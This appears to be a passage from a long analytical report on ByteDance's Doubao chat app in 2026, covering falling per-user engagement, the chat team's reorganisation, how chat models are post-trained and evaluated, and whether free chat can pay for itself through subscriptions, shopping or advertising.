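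Doubao gained 37 million monthly users between June and September, but total use barely grew because average use per person fell. Multiplying the averages by the number of users gives a rise of about 3 percent in total launches, from 29.3 billion to 30.2 billion, and about 1 percent in total time. Given the doubt about mini-programs, total time in the app may even have fallen. It did if as few as five million of September's 419 million users never opened the app itself.

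Newcomers could explain part of the decline. If June's users had carried on as before, the 37 million extra users would have had to average 23 launches and 16 minutes a month to cause the whole decline. That many launches is plausible for people who are only trying the app. But 16 minutes is very little, about a ninth of June's average, so some established users had probably cut back too.

The slump did not extend to DeepSeek, the assistant from the Chinese AI company of that name. Its users opened it 5.8 percent more often in September than in June and spent 9.5 percent longer in it. They now spend 136.7 minutes a month in it, slightly more than Doubao's users spend in Doubao.

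The implications for chat are less clear, because QuestMobile counts launches and minutes whether people are chatting, making pictures or shopping. ByteDance's withdrawal of user-made chatbot characters in July may account for some of the lost time, since people who talk to a character for company are likely to stay longer than people who want a fact. Some office tasks may have moved to Doubao Work after its launch in late August. Faster or better answers would also reduce the minutes without meaning that chat had declined. Only ByteDance has the number and length of ordinary conversations, which an analyst would need to separate these causes.

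Little or none of the decline can be a result of the changes to the general session team. LatePost reported them on 22 September, when most of the month was over, and a smaller team would take time to affect the product. The decline could have contributed to the changes, though no source makes this connection. Outsiders learned of the drop only in November, but ByteDance can see its own figures daily, and its managers may have known by late summer that new users were adding little to the time people spent in the app.

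### Doubao and its rivals

Among AI apps that people install themselves, Doubao has far more users than any Chinese rival. The table gives QuestMobile's newest figures for the three largest apps and their changes from June to September.

| App | Monthly users, March 2026 | Monthly users, June 2026 | Launches per user, September | Minutes per user, September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | 345 million | 382 million | 72.0 (down 6.1%) | 132.5 (down 7.8%) |
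| Qwen | 166 million | 167 million | No figure found | No figure found |
| DeepSeek | 127 million | 130 million | 65.9 (up 5.8%) | 136.7 (up 9.5%) |

In June, Doubao had more monthly users than Qwen and DeepSeek combined. If the insiders' figure is right, more people opened Doubao on an ordinary day than opened Qwen in all of June. For September, 每日经济新闻 mentions Qwen and Yuanbao only in a headline, which puts Doubao and DeepSeek far ahead of both in frequency of use and time spent.

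Qwen's figures show that a surge in users can fade quickly. Xsignal, whose totals run higher than QuestMobile's, put Qwen at 72 million monthly users in January, 322 million in February and between 170 and 190 million in the months after the giveaway. Qwen passed 200 million again in June. DeepSeek had 20 percent fewer users in June than a year earlier, but the average time per user more than doubled. Its remaining users probably rely on it for longer tasks, which would also help explain why its averages kept rising in September while Doubao's fell.

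Chinese phones also have built-in AI assistants, which QuestMobile measures separately, according to TechNode's *QuestMobile* (2026). In September, these assistants had 783 million monthly users, compared with 546 million for all AI-native apps. The larger figure combines several manufacturers' products, and many of those users may only have pressed a button on a new phone. Doubao's ranking as China's most used AI app therefore depends on excluding the built-in assistants, which seems reasonable when comparing single products.

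ChatGPT is harder to compare because OpenAI reports weekly users. 字母榜 put it at 900 million weekly users in September 2026, 50 million of them paying. The latest weekly figure for Doubao is QuestMobile's 155 million from December 2025, which is too old for a fair comparison. But an app's weekly users cannot be fewer than its daily users or more than its monthly ones. With 200 million daily users and 419 million monthly users, Doubao had a weekly audience between those two numbers in September, or 22 to 47 percent of ChatGPT's.

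That leaves Doubao well behind, but nearly all its users are in China, where OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT. Dola, the version for other countries, had only just passed 10 million daily users at the end of 2025, and ByteDance was aiming for 30 million by the end of 2026, according to Cheng.

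## What does a chat team do, and which work could shrink?

A chat team's workload depends less on the number of users than on how many models, features and kinds of conversation it maintains. The same set of instructions can serve two million people or 200 million. A team can therefore shrink while its audience grows, provided some of its work is dropped, moved elsewhere or automated.

ByteDance does not appear to have published how Doubao handles a question, so the steps below are general industry practice, except where a source describes Doubao itself.

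### One question, from start to finish

Suppose a user types, "Can I take my power bank on tomorrow's flight?" A program combines the question with the company's standing instructions, the date and the earlier messages in the session. It has to supply all of this each time because a language model retains nothing between calls. Long conversations take more computing to process, so someone has to decide how much of them to keep. If the user mentioned an hour ago that the flight was to Tokyo, dropping that message could make the answer wrong.

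The software then selects a model. Many products use a small, cheap model for easy questions and a larger one for hard questions, or let the user choose. Doubao offers at least some choice. ByteDance launched the Doubao 2.0 models in February 2026, according to the Taiwanese financial news site 鉅亨網 (*字節跳動「豆包 2.0」上線！性能對標GPT-5.2、Gemini 3 Pro 但成本更低*). They came in three general sizes, Pro, Lite and Mini, and ByteDance made Pro available through the app's "Expert" mode. LatePost reported that small models handle Doubao's conversations, which suggests that ordinary questions go to something smaller than Pro, but no report identifies those models as Lite or Mini.

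Airline rules change, so a good answer about power banks needs current information. In most assistants, the model can request a search by writing a query. A program runs the search and adds the results to the text, and the model continues from there. Some answers will be out of date if the app searches too rarely, but searching for every question would make it slower and more expensive to run.

The model generates its answer one token at a time. It could reply in a sentence, list the limits for different battery sizes, or ask how large the power bank is. The app then records what the user does, such as pressing thumbs-down, copying the text or rephrasing the question. These signals are hard to interpret, since a user who leaves without responding may be satisfied or may have given up.

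In Chinese technology companies, "strategy" (策略) usually means the rules and data that steer an algorithm, as distinct from the design of screens. In a chat product, it covers most of the choices about how the assistant responds, including when to search, how long an answer should be, what tone to take and when to ask a follow-up question. Ant Design's *Conversation design*, a guide from the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, advises designers to establish the user's intent and the assistant's role before they plan the dialogue, and warns that software often misidentifies intent.

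At ByteDance, strategy can also mean deciding what a model should learn. The company has advertised a language-model strategy job that involves defining what training data is needed, finding ways to produce it, and monitoring its cost and quality. That job covers several countries and is probably not in Doubao's general session team, but the team's work may have included similar tasks. According to 字母榜, the "conversation" the team worked on also included the pictures, speech and video that people make inside the chat.

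### How Seed turns a base model into a chat model

Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions. Given the question about the power bank, it might produce three more questions that travellers often ask, because many web pages list such questions. Post-training changes this behaviour in several steps.

Trainers usually begin with example conversations that contain good answers. They adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make each token of a good answer more probable. The model learns to address the question, keep to a suitable format and stop when the answer is complete.

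Writing a good example answer is slower and harder than choosing the better of two, so people, or another AI model, compare pairs of answers to the same question. Engineers use these choices to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score. In the standard formula, the probability that answer A beats answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are their scores. Equal scores give 50 percent, and a one-point lead for A gives about 73 percent.

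In reinforcement learning, the chat model produces several answers to each question, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Engineers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the earlier version of the model, because training also reinforces any flaw in the scores. For example, if the reward model scores long answers slightly too high, the chat model's answers can become long-winded.

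*ByteDance's Latest Thinking Model, Seed-Thinking-v1.5 Technical Details Disclosed* describes two kinds of reward that ByteDance Seed used for a reasoning model it released in 2025. For problems with a definite answer, a second AI model checked the result. An improved version of this checker, which compared the reasoning step by step, was more than 99 percent accurate. For creative writing, which has no correct answer, Seed based the rewards on comparisons between pairs of responses. Everyday chat needs both methods. If a user asks about the size limit for a power bank, software can check the limit given, but whether the reply is clear and suitably brief is a matter of preference.

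In mid-August 2026, Seed reorganised this work into four departments, whose leaders all report to its head, Wu Yonghui. ITBear's *字节Seed再调整* (2026) lists the departments.

| Department | Head | Reported work |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrain Data | Li Chenggang | Unites the data teams for text, code, vision and speech, and supplies data for very large and multimodal models |
| Horizon RL | Tang Shengyu | Uses reinforcement learning to raise the models' general intelligence |
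| Product Posttrain-Work | Qin Yujia | Combines and releases models for agents and office tasks, including the task modes of Doubao and Dola |
| Product Posttrain-Chat | Zhu Wenjia | Combines and releases conversation models for consumer apps |

ITBear describes Product Posttrain-Chat as the former Application team under a new name, with its staff kept together. By contrast, *29岁曾妍背后，字节正在组建一支怎样的AI军团？*, an article on the Chinese technology news site 雷峰网, describes the post-training staff as dividing into Work and Chat. If 雷峰网 is right, some of the people who LatePost says moved from Chat to Work may simply have followed tasks that now belonged to Work.

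*字节讨论训超5万亿参数模型* (陈 and 高, LatePost, 2026) reported that ByteDance was discussing a model with more than 5 trillion parameters, and that the reorganisation was also redividing Seed's duties and resources to build it. By comparison, Seed's 2025 reasoning model had 200 billion parameters and used 20 billion of them for each token, according to ByteDance Seed.

Doubao's everyday chat still needs small models because running a model of 5 trillion parameters for every casual question would cost far too much. In a speech on 3 December 2026, Zhu said that small models may do well on everyday tasks but have a low ceiling on rare ones (IT之家, *字节朱文佳回应“Seed 为何不蒸馏”*, 2026). He was arguing for larger models, so he had a reason to stress the ceiling. If he is right, further post-training of a small chat model eventually yields little, and the same people can achieve more on a larger one.

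### Several small chat models become one

IT之家's summary of LatePost's report does not give the number of small models that the post-training staff merged around June 2026, or describe what each model had done.

If there were five models before the merger, each would have needed its own training data, training runs, tests and releases. A new rule on medical advice would have meant five rounds of work, instead of one after the merger. If the old models handled different kinds of question, the merger also removed the need for rules to send each question to the right model. Writing such rules is strategy work, so the merger may have reduced the session team's work as well as Seed's.

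Merging the models saves less testing than it seems to. If separate models used to handle homework and small talk, the merged model still has to pass tests in both. Only the tests that every old model needed, such as those for safety and basic facts, drop from five rounds to one.

A single model also has to serve users who want different kinds of answers. Someone at an airport gate wants one line about the power bank, a student wants every step of a proof, and a person who has just lost a job may want neither a short answer nor a lecture. Five models could each learn one style, but the merged model has to infer the right style from the conversation. New training examples that improve its homework answers can make its small talk worse, so engineers have to retest everything after each change. A bad release also affects every user at once.

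Several groups at ByteDance now need changes to the same model, and someone has to decide which changes go into each release. This is probably the job that LatePost says changed hands twice in a month. According to ITBear, the department's main duty is to combine and release conversation models, so the post was significant.

LatePost attributed the transfers out of Product Posttrain-Chat to a fall in demand, and the merger could have caused part of that fall. A merger is a large project that leaves less routine work once it is done, and this one finished about three months before LatePost's report.

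### How to tell whether an answer is better

Evaluators often test a new version of a chat model by paired comparison. A judge sees a question and two answers, in random order and without labels, and picks the better one. If the versions are equally good, each should win about half the time.

Small improvements are hard to distinguish from luck. Suppose the new version would win 52 percent of the time in the long run. In 100 comparisons, its score will typically be off by about five percentage points, so a result of 52 gives almost no evidence that the new version is better. The evaluators need roughly 1.96/d² comparisons, where d is the distance from 50 percent, written as a decimal. For 52 percent, d is 0.02, so they need about 4,900 comparisons.

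This formula assumes the usual 5 percent significance and 80 percent power, so two equally good versions will seem to differ in 5 percent of tests, and the evaluators will detect a real difference of the given size 80 percent of the time. The last column below assumes that a judge spends three minutes on each pair.

| True win rate of the new version | Comparisons needed | Hours of judging |
|---|---|---|
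| 60% | About 200 | 10 |
| 55% | About 780 | 39 |
| 52% | About 4,900 | 245 |
| 51% | About 19,600 | 980 |

Ties add to the work. If judges can't choose between the answers in 30 percent of cases, 4,900 useful comparisons require 7,000 pairs.

ByteDance Seed has published one result of this kind. It reported that its 2025 model beat DeepSeek's R1 by 8 percent in win rate on non-reasoning tasks, as judged by people. Detecting that difference would have taken about 300 comparisons if the figure means 58 percent against 42, or about 1,200 if it means 54 against 46.

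Halving the size of an improvement quadruples the number of comparisons needed to detect it. This matters for a mature chat product, where the large improvements may already have been made. 字母榜 cites Tang Jie, the founder of the Chinese AI company Zhipu, who said early in 2026 that consumers could hardly notice further gains in a model's intelligence. It also cites a Duke University study of 69 models from 12 companies, which found that their answers to creative tasks were becoming more alike. If Doubao's new versions now win 51 percent of comparisons where they once won 55, each improvement takes 25 times as many comparisons to confirm and is worth less to users. Managers could reasonably decide to look for fewer improvements.

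The number of comparisons a team needs does not depend on the number of users, so growth from 100 million to 200 million users does not by itself double the work. Similarly, an opinion poll in a large country needs no bigger sample than one in a small country. But a larger audience may bring more varied questions, and a team that wants separate results for homework, cooking and law needs a full sample for each.

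The second common method, the live experiment, can detect smaller changes as an app grows. The company gives the new version to a random group of users, keeps a similar group on the old one, and compares their behaviour. In an app with 200 million users, a group of 1 percent has two million people. If half of them normally return the next day, the experiment could detect a change of about 0.14 percentage points, or 2,800 people. An app with two million users would have only 20,000 people in each group and could detect only changes of about 1.4 points or more.

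No source describes the experiments that Doubao runs, but an app of its size can measure tiny effects on user behaviour without anyone reading an answer. This could replace some human judging, but not all of it, because behaviour is a poor guide to quality. A user who gets a confident but wrong answer about the power bank will be satisfied until the security check. People may also come back because the app flatters them, or leave sooner because it gave a better answer.

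If the team tests 20 changes that make no difference, there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one will look like a significant improvement. So someone has to choose the measure of success before the test and record the failures.

### Splitting up the evaluators

ByteDance has advertised jobs on a Model Evaluation Team in Flow, the division that makes Doubao and Dola. This may be the independent evaluation team that, according to LatePost, Zhao Qi split among the business groups. According to one advertisement, the team is responsible for the whole evaluation process, from designing the method to finding faults and suggesting remedies. Another was for someone to set priorities and schedules for the team's many projects.

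ByteDance's *AI Product Manager (Evaluation)* (2025), a Singapore vacancy posted on 6 November, two months after Zhao arrived, still describes a single team. If this was the team he broke up, he probably did so later. But companies often reuse old text in job advertisements, and the Singapore staff may have worked mainly on the overseas app.

Splitting a central team has advantages. Product groups no longer have to wait their turn for an evaluation, and evaluators who work beside the designers learn which faults matter. An evaluator in the transactions group, for example, will soon learn that a wrong price does more harm than a clumsy sentence. Evaluators can also influence a feature while it is still easy to change, instead of reporting on it at the end.

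The main loss is the evaluators' independence, because a manager who needs a feature to succeed now also supervises the people who judge it. Even without cheating, the group can skew the results by choosing favourable questions, stopping a test on a good day, or reporting the best of 20 attempts. Standards may also diverge between groups, until a score of 80 from one no longer means the same as an 80 from another.

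The merged chat model makes these problems worse. When several groups share a model, the transactions group may approve a change that improves conversations about shopping but makes the assistant try to sell things to people who only wanted advice. The group's own tests could miss this. A central evaluation team would be well placed to catch it, and so would the session team, which was also losing people. ByteDance could reduce the risk by making every group run a common set of tests before a release. None of the reports mentions whether it does.

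ByteDance kept some model evaluation centralized. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) describes a unit at the same level as Seed and Flow, whose duties include setting standards and evaluating quality for the company's foundation models. In October, Seed also created a department for safety and alignment (making models behave as people intend), whose work includes writing rules for model behavior and testing model safety. Some members of the chat model team moved there, according to 联合早报's *字节跳动设立AI安全与对齐部门 防范AI代理风险*. A foundation model can pass all these tests and still give long-winded answers in the app, so neither department fully replaces a team that judges Doubao's everyday conversation.

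### How much of this work can AI do?

Judging answers is one of the easier parts of a chat team's work to automate. An AI grader can compare thousands of pairs of answers overnight, and the accuracy of Seed's checker shows how well this can work when a correct answer exists. For everyday tasks in the same project, in 2025, Seed still relied on human judges to compare its model with DeepSeek's. Graders have since improved along with the models behind them, but questions of taste still have no correct answer to check against.

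An imperfect grader can still be useful if its mistakes are random. If it agrees with human judges 80 percent of the time and its errors favour neither version, a true win rate of 52 percent would appear as 51.2 percent. The evaluators would then need about 13,600 comparisons instead of 4,900, which software could handle much more easily than people could.

Systematic errors are more serious. AI graders often favor longer answers, or the answer that comes first. Showing each pair in both orders largely removes the position effect. The length preference is harder to remove because some long answers are better. If a new chat model writes more than the old one, a biased grader will favor it, and a larger sample will only make the wrong result look more certain. People still have to compare the grader's choices with their own and correct its instructions, though a few careful evaluators can do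 this for many automatic comparisons.

AI can also do parts of strategy work, such as sorting complaints, drafting instructions and proposing test questions. Decisions about what the assistant should do when good aims conflict are harder to hand over, because they require choosing what the company wants. A model can list the arguments for a warmer or a briefer Doubao, but someone at ByteDance has to take responsibility for the choice.

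The summaries of LatePost's report by IT之家 and DoNews mention falling demand for chat post-training, the commercial limits of chat and Zhao's interest in output per employee. 字母榜 blames costs and diminishing returns. Liu Xing called the change a new division of work in the statement that IT之家 reproduced. None of the main accounts supports the idea that ByteDance was replacing its chat staff with AI.

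Automation is one way to raise output per employee, so it could have played an unreported part. But Liu said that many of the eight people who moved to other teams are still doing the same work. If that is right, software has not taken over that work. No account includes a reason for the other three people's departures.

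## Does free chat pay for itself?

Doubao's free chat almost certainly costs ByteDance far more than it earns. In June 2026 LatePost reported that the app took in less than 1 million yuan a day and used tens of millions of yuan's worth of computing. In September, according to IT之家's summary, LatePost wrote that chat products had begun to show their limits as a business this year. The June figures are the best evidence for that claim, but the size of the loss is uncertain, and plain text conversation may account for the smaller part of it.

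### Where the figures come from

字母榜 repeated both figures in its September commentary without naming a source. They come from 高 and 陈 (2026), *字节豆包日收入不足百万，Seedance毛利率达70%*, which LatePost published on 16 June. The article says the revenue came "mainly" from shopping commissions, which 字母榜 changed to "almost all".

LatePost stated the revenue without saying how it knew. The cost is its own estimate for May, based on Volcano Engine's public prices, the profit margin on the Doubao models and the habits of Doubao's users. Such an estimate is roughly what a business customer would pay for the same computing, minus the profit. LatePost did not publish the margin it used, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation. The estimate also excludes the cost of the data centres that ByteDance builds to train the models.

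Across 200 million daily users, 1 million yuan in daily revenue is half a fen per user (a fen is a hundredth of a yuan). If "tens of millions" means 20 to 50 million, computing costs are 10 to 25 fen per user, or at least 20 to 50 times the revenue. In the same article, LatePost wrote that Seedance, ByteDance's video-generating model, brought in more than 1 billion yuan a month, roughly enough to offset Doubao's computing costs. That would put those costs at about 33 million yuan a day, or 17 fen per user, near the middle of the range.

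A week later, Tan Dai of Volcano Engine told reporters that every circulating figure for Seedance's revenue was too high, according to *2亿人用不活一个豆包* (摩根商研所, 2026). This casts doubt on LatePost's figure for Seedance, but Tan does not appear to have disputed its figures for Doubao.

Other estimates are much higher, mostly because they measure something else.

| Estimate | Yuan per day | Yuan per daily user |
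|---|---|---|
| App revenue (LatePost) | Under 1 million | Under 0.005 |
| App computing (LatePost) | "Tens of millions", taken as 20 to 50 million | 0.10 to 0.25 |
| Token processing (Xsignal) | About 22 million | 0.11 |
| Two Chinese brokers | 130 to 240 million | Not comparable |
| Breakdown on the programmers' site CSDN | 720 million | Not comparable |

Xsignal's figure of 8 billion yuan a year, reported in 聯合新聞網's *大陸AI應用收錢難 豆包推出付費版流失600萬用戶*, fits LatePost's estimate, though the article does not explain how Xsignal reached it. The last two rows come from *字节开始跟你算账了* (黄青春, 2026), an article for the business site Huxiu. The CSDN figure is all 180 trillion tokens that the Doubao models process in a day, multiplied by 4 yuan per million. The brokers, Guolian and Minsheng, seem to have priced the same total at a lower rate. But that total includes business customers' tokens, which those customers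 pay for. The brokers' range would be consistent with LatePost's if the app accounted for between 8 and 38 percent of the tokens.

The CSDN figure is too high to believe, even for the whole business. It comes to 263 billion yuan a year, more than the 200 billion ByteDance reportedly budgeted for all its capital spending in 2026.

### Why another question costs money

Douyin stores a video once and sends copies to everyone who watches it. Each copy uses some bandwidth, but the video already exists, usually at no cost to ByteDance. Doubao has to generate each answer afresh, and every token takes time on an expensive chip. *“AI免费”退场？* (董静怡, 2026), a report for the 21st Century Business Herald, cites an AI practitioner who said that the cost of serving one more request to a large model stays constant, and rises as the context gets longer.

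Huxiu's article goes further and says that AI services gain no savings from scale. That is too strong, because a chip can process many people's requests at once, so a busy service usually pays less per answer than a quiet one. Still, serving one more answer costs far more than serving one more video view.

Chat software resends the earlier messages with each new question, so a long conversation involves far more old text than new. If each question and its answer total 500 tokens, 20 exchanges produce 10,000 tokens of new text, but the software also resends 95,000 tokens of old text. Companies make this old text much cheaper to process by caching, which means storing the results of earlier processing for reuse. But the stored results take up scarce memory, and the model still has to consult them for every new token.

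Pictures and speech need more computing than a typed question. A model turns an uploaded photograph into a large number of tokens, and a video call keeps sending new images. Reasoning is also expensive because the model writes out long intermediate steps that the user may never read. LatePost estimated that text chat costs only a few fen per user for 15 to 20 minutes a day, and that reasoning, image recognition, voice and video chat cost several times to dozens of times as much. Its figure for time spent may be too high, since QuestMobile's averages imply about nine minutes a day on the phone app.

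If "a few fen" means three, text chat for 200 million people costs 6 million yuan a day, or 12 to 30 percent of the total. At five fen, the share is 20 to 50 percent. Text chat would lose money in either case, but ByteDance could reduce the loss considerably by limiting video calls and long reasoning without restricting ordinary conversation. 字母榜 is right that Doubao loses more the more people talk to it, but the size of the loss also depends heavily on what they use it for.

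### Paid tiers

ByteDance began selling Doubao subscriptions on 24 June 2026. The prices below are in yuan, and the quotas apply to office tasks and "Expert" mode.

| Tier | Per month | Per year | Quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 68 | 688 | At least 5 times the free quota |
| Enhanced | 200 | 2,048 | 4 times Standard |
| Premium | 500 | 5,088 | 10 times Standard |

Subscribers get the larger Doubao 2.1 Pro model, while free users get 2.1 Turbo, according to 凤凰网财经's *一年6000块的豆包，凭什么让用户掏钱？* (2026). ByteDance promised to keep everyday functions free and continue improving them, so it is charging for demanding work, such as analysing data or operating a computer, rather than for chat. Subscriptions could subsidise free chat, but that would not be evidence that chat pays for itself.

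A month after the launch, ByteDance had published neither subscriber numbers nor revenue, according to 路雨晴's *豆包收费背后* (2026). Later subscriber figures may include people who pay nothing. On 31 August ByteDance offered university students three free months, according to 站长之家's *豆包推出开学季学生优惠 大学生可免费领取3个月专业版订阅*, on top of an existing student price of 38 yuan a month. It had already promised Doubao phone owners free quotas until the end of the year.

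Early customers disagreed about whether the paid plans were worth the price. A woman who works in online retail told 路雨晴 that the 200-yuan plan helped her earn at least 2,000 yuan more a month. In ETtoday's *陸「平民AI」豆包付費版差評如潮* (2026), an AI researcher on the 68-yuan plan complained that she had hit both the five-hour and the seven-day limit within ten conversations. Another subscriber said Doubao had confused debits with credits in his bank records and failed to correct the mistake when he pointed it out. These are anecdotes, but ByteDance has a financial reason to limit use. Without limits, it could lose more on a 68-yuan subscriber who ran heavy tasks all day than on a free user.

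Doubao would need about 9 to 22 million subscribers on its cheapest plan, or 2.3 to 5.8 percent of its monthly users in June, to cover computing costs of 20 to 50 million yuan a day. The real number would be higher, since subscribers use more computing and some pay a reduced price. The investment bank Morgan Stanley considered subscription rates of 0.3 to 3 percent, which it expected to bring in $101 million to $1.5 billion a year, or 1.9 to 28 million yuan a day at about 6.8 yuan to the dollar. Only revenue at the top of that range would cover the computing costs, and only if LatePost's estimate of them is not too low.

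ChatGPT shows that people will pay for an assistant. By 字母榜's figures, about 5.6 percent of its weekly users subscribe, near the top of the range Doubao needs, though the share of monthly users would be smaller. Chinese consumers are used to paying less. According to 路雨晴, the average paying customer of Tencent's music apps spends 12 yuan a month. Baidu began charging for its chatbot in November 2023 and made it free again in April 2025. LatePost noted that ByteDance has helped keep prices down by offering free novels, short dramas and music in competition with companies that had spent years persuading people to pay.

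AICPB estimated that Doubao lost about 6 million users, or 1.8 percent, in May after news of the charges came out, and AICPB's founder called the decline worrying. But nobody had been charged yet, and QuestMobile's estimate of Doubao's users reached a new high by June, so the announcement caused a brief dip at most. ByteDance denied to Caixin that costs had forced it to charge.

### Shopping and "transaction dialogue"

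Since March 2026, people have been able to buy goods from Douyin's shops within a Doubao conversation, and Doubao earns a commission on each sale. LatePost put these sales at only about 10 million yuan a day, or 5 fen per daily user. Doubao's revenue from them is below 1 million yuan a day, so the average commission must be under 10 percent. At that rate, sales would have to grow at least 20 to 50 times to cover the cost of computing.

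The transactions team works on this business. Liu Xing said, in a statement IT之家 reproduced, that staff who moved to the team were improving dialogue there. Suppose a user writes that their kettle has broken. The assistant has to recognise that the user may want to buy a new one, ask about size or budget without becoming tiresome, suggest a few suitable models and answer a question about delivery. A mistake at any point can lose the sale, so a better answer can bring in money here, unlike in general chat.

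A hypothetical example shows how much revenue better dialogue could add. If 2 percent of 200 million daily users discuss something they might buy, and 3 percent of those people place an order averaging 80 yuan, sales come to 9.6 million yuan a day, close to LatePost's figure. An 8 percent commission on those sales is 768,000 yuan. If better dialogue raises the share who order from 3 percent to 4, revenue rises by 256,000 yuan a day, or 93 million a year. That would easily cover the pay of a few specialists, but only about 1 percent of the app's computing costs.

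By contrast, a better answer about the causes of the First World War earns ByteDance nothing, and may prompt more questions that it has to pay to answer. However, cutting the people who work on such answers saves very little. If ByteDance had dismissed 25 people who each cost it 1 million yuan a year, the annual saving would have paid for about one day of Doubao's computing. Chat's losses are a reason to move skilled people to work that earns money, but a poor explanation for cutting staff to save on salaries.

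Better dialogue may not be enough to sell much. LatePost cited a 2017 argument by Huang Zheng, founder of the shopping platform Pinduoduo, that people often shop without a purpose and enjoy looking around, as they would at Disneyland. People who shop this way may not want an assistant to do it for them.

ByteDance's changes in the autumn suggest that it was looking for ways to earn money from Doubao. In October, 字母榜 found livestreamed sales from Douyin among Doubao's recommendations, and shopping coupons in conversations unrelated to shopping, including one that came with a remark about the colder weather. By 10 November the app had a shopping page that recommended goods based on the user's tastes. In 字母榜's test, the page showed beds after a reporter had watched videos about beds on Douyin, though ByteDance had not confirmed that it used Douyin data in this way. On 24 November IT之家 reported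 a limited test of "Doubao Shopping", which had its own place in the app's side menu. A shopping page can earn commissions without the model writing an answer for every product, so it costs less than selling through conversation.

For now, ByteDance is also paying to attract shoppers. During the Double 11 sales, a carton of milk that cost 113 yuan on Douyin cost 102 through Doubao, which supplied a coupon. The discount, about 10 percent, is more than the average commission. Some of these customers would have bought the same milk on Douyin anyway, and ByteDance as a whole gained nothing from giving them the coupon. A rise in Doubao's sales this autumn would therefore be weak evidence of profit. IT之家 cited an earlier 36Kr report that the plan was aimed at returns in 2027 and later.

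### Advertising

Douyin can put an advertisement between two videos, but an assistant has fewer natural places for one. Wang Xiaojie, a professor at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, warned in Huxiu's article that users could easily see advertising in AI answers as "poisoning". If Doubao recommends a medicine, users need to know whether its maker paid for the recommendation.

OpenAI's partial solution is to show advertisements to adults on ChatGPT's free and cheapest paid plans, labelled as sponsored and kept separate from the answers. In October 2026 it announced a test of picture advertisements beside image generation in the United States, according to NOWnews' *ChatGPT生成圖片也有廣告！免費版、Go受影響 10月美國先行測試* (2026). Free users can turn advertising off, but then get a smaller daily quota.

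Doubao's users opened the app about 977 million times a day in June, based on QuestMobile's averages. If each launch showed one advertisement, it would have to earn 2 to 5 fen, or 20 to 51 yuan per thousand, to cover the computing costs LatePost estimates. That makes advertising at least worth trying, especially since ByteDance already sells so much of it on Douyin. The greater risk is that advertisements could make users trust Doubao less, and its rivals are free and easy to switch to.

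### The 4 billion dollar business

ByteDance earns substantial revenue from AI. At the end of July, several outlets reported that its large-model business had reached annualised revenue of $4 billion (for example, 聯合新聞網, *字節跳動重組AI及To B業務 涉豆包、火山引擎等*; Li, 2026, *ByteDance merges Lark with Doubao after AI revenue hits US$4B run rate*). The reports are so alike that they probably share one source. According to 聯合新聞網, the figure is based on average consumption in July, so it projects that month's use, worth about $333 million, over a year. ByteDance had not earned $4 billion in the previous twelve months, and the figure is revenue before the cost of chips and electricity.

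"Consumption" here most likely means what customers used and paid for, mainly companies that rent models through Volcano Engine. None of the reports breaks the total down. The total may include some Doubao subscriptions or Feishu's AI products, but subscriptions were only weeks old in July. Free conversations should add nothing to it, since no customer pays for them.

June's volume of more than 180 trillion tokens a day doesn't measure income either, because it includes both free and paid use. Dividing the annualised revenue by the annualised token volume gives an average of about 0.4 yuan per million tokens, but this doesn't show what any actual customer pays.

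The $4 billion comes to roughly 75 million yuan a day, more than LatePost's estimate for running the app. ByteDance may therefore be able to cover Doubao's costs from its business sales, depending on their profit margin, though that would not make the app itself profitable. Similarly, 天极网's *字节AI应用整合* (2026) reported that the company's video product Seedance earns more through Volcano Engine than through ByteDance's own creative apps, Jimeng and Xiaoyunque. It also reported that the growth of those two apps had not produced matching returns.

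### The case for running chat at a loss

A person at ByteDance told LatePost that the company could use Doubao's audience to catch up in new directions, which is a reasonable commercial argument. At 20 to 50 million yuan a day, the app's computing costs 7 to 18 billion yuan a year, or 4 to 9 percent of the 2026 capital budget. In return, ByteDance can show its new products to 200 million people every day.

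Xiaodou, a separate personal assistant that carries out errands, opened for public testing on 24 November. Doubao users can transfer its memories of their jobs, habits and preferences to Xiaodou so they don't have to introduce themselves again, 聯合新聞網 reported. Competitors can't easily buy those memories, which come from ordinary chat, including chat that earns nothing.

The argument works only if enough people move to products that make money and would not have come through Douyin anyway. ByteDance has published nothing that would settle this. Waiting to make money from chat is also risky. LatePost contrasted Toutiao, which built its advertising business within two years while still growing, with the video app Kuaishou, which started selling advertising systematically only when growth was slowing and paid more to catch up.

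Cheaper computing could shrink the loss. In May DeepSeek permanently cut the price of its V4-Pro model by 75 percent, while Xiaomi announced cuts of up to 99 percent and Tencent up to 97.5 percent, according to 世界新聞網's *豆包開始收費…價格戰vs.訂閱制 中美AI商業模式對決*. These cuts don't prove that computing became cheaper, because a company in a price war may sell below cost. Moonshot AI, by contrast, raised the input price of its Kimi model by 58 percent in April, and in July it stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions because it was short of computing power.

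If Doubao's own costs fell by 75 percent and usage stayed the same, computing would still cost 5 to 12.5 million yuan a day. Costs would have to fall by at least 95 to 98 percent to match the revenue LatePost reported. Usage is also unlikely to stay the same. The Doubao models' token volume rose by half between March and June, because cheaper computing also encourages ByteDance to offer longer reasoning and more video. Lower costs could make plain text chat nearly free to run within a few years, but the app as a whole will probably still need revenue from subscriptions, shopping or advertising.

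## Where did ByteDance move its people in 2026?

ByteDance had already moved much larger groups over the summer before the changes to Doubao's chat team at the end of it. It put Feishu's product team under Zhao Qi, added the makers of two developer tools, and launched an office product for them to work on. Its chief executive explained the shift to staff nearly seven weeks before LatePost's report.

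### Zhao Qi's first year at Doubao

Zhao took over Doubao's product in late September 2025. He had previously run human resources for ByteDance's AI staff, reporting to Hua Wei, the company's head of personnel. In the new job he reported to Zhu Jun, the vice-president in charge of Flow, according to TAIBO's *ByteFlow team adjustment* (2025). The managers of Doubao's desktop version, mobile app and model strategy began reporting to Zhao. Tong Yao, a product manager at Feishu, ByteDance's office software, also gained a secondary reporting line to him. ByteDance was therefore tying Doubao to Feishu ten months before it merged their product teams.

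In February 2026, AFP still named Zhu Jun, whom it called Alex Zhu, as Doubao's leader. AFP was probably right, since Zhao ran the product and Zhu ran the division above it. By July the press was calling Zhao the head of Doubao, but reports of that month's merger don't name his superior.

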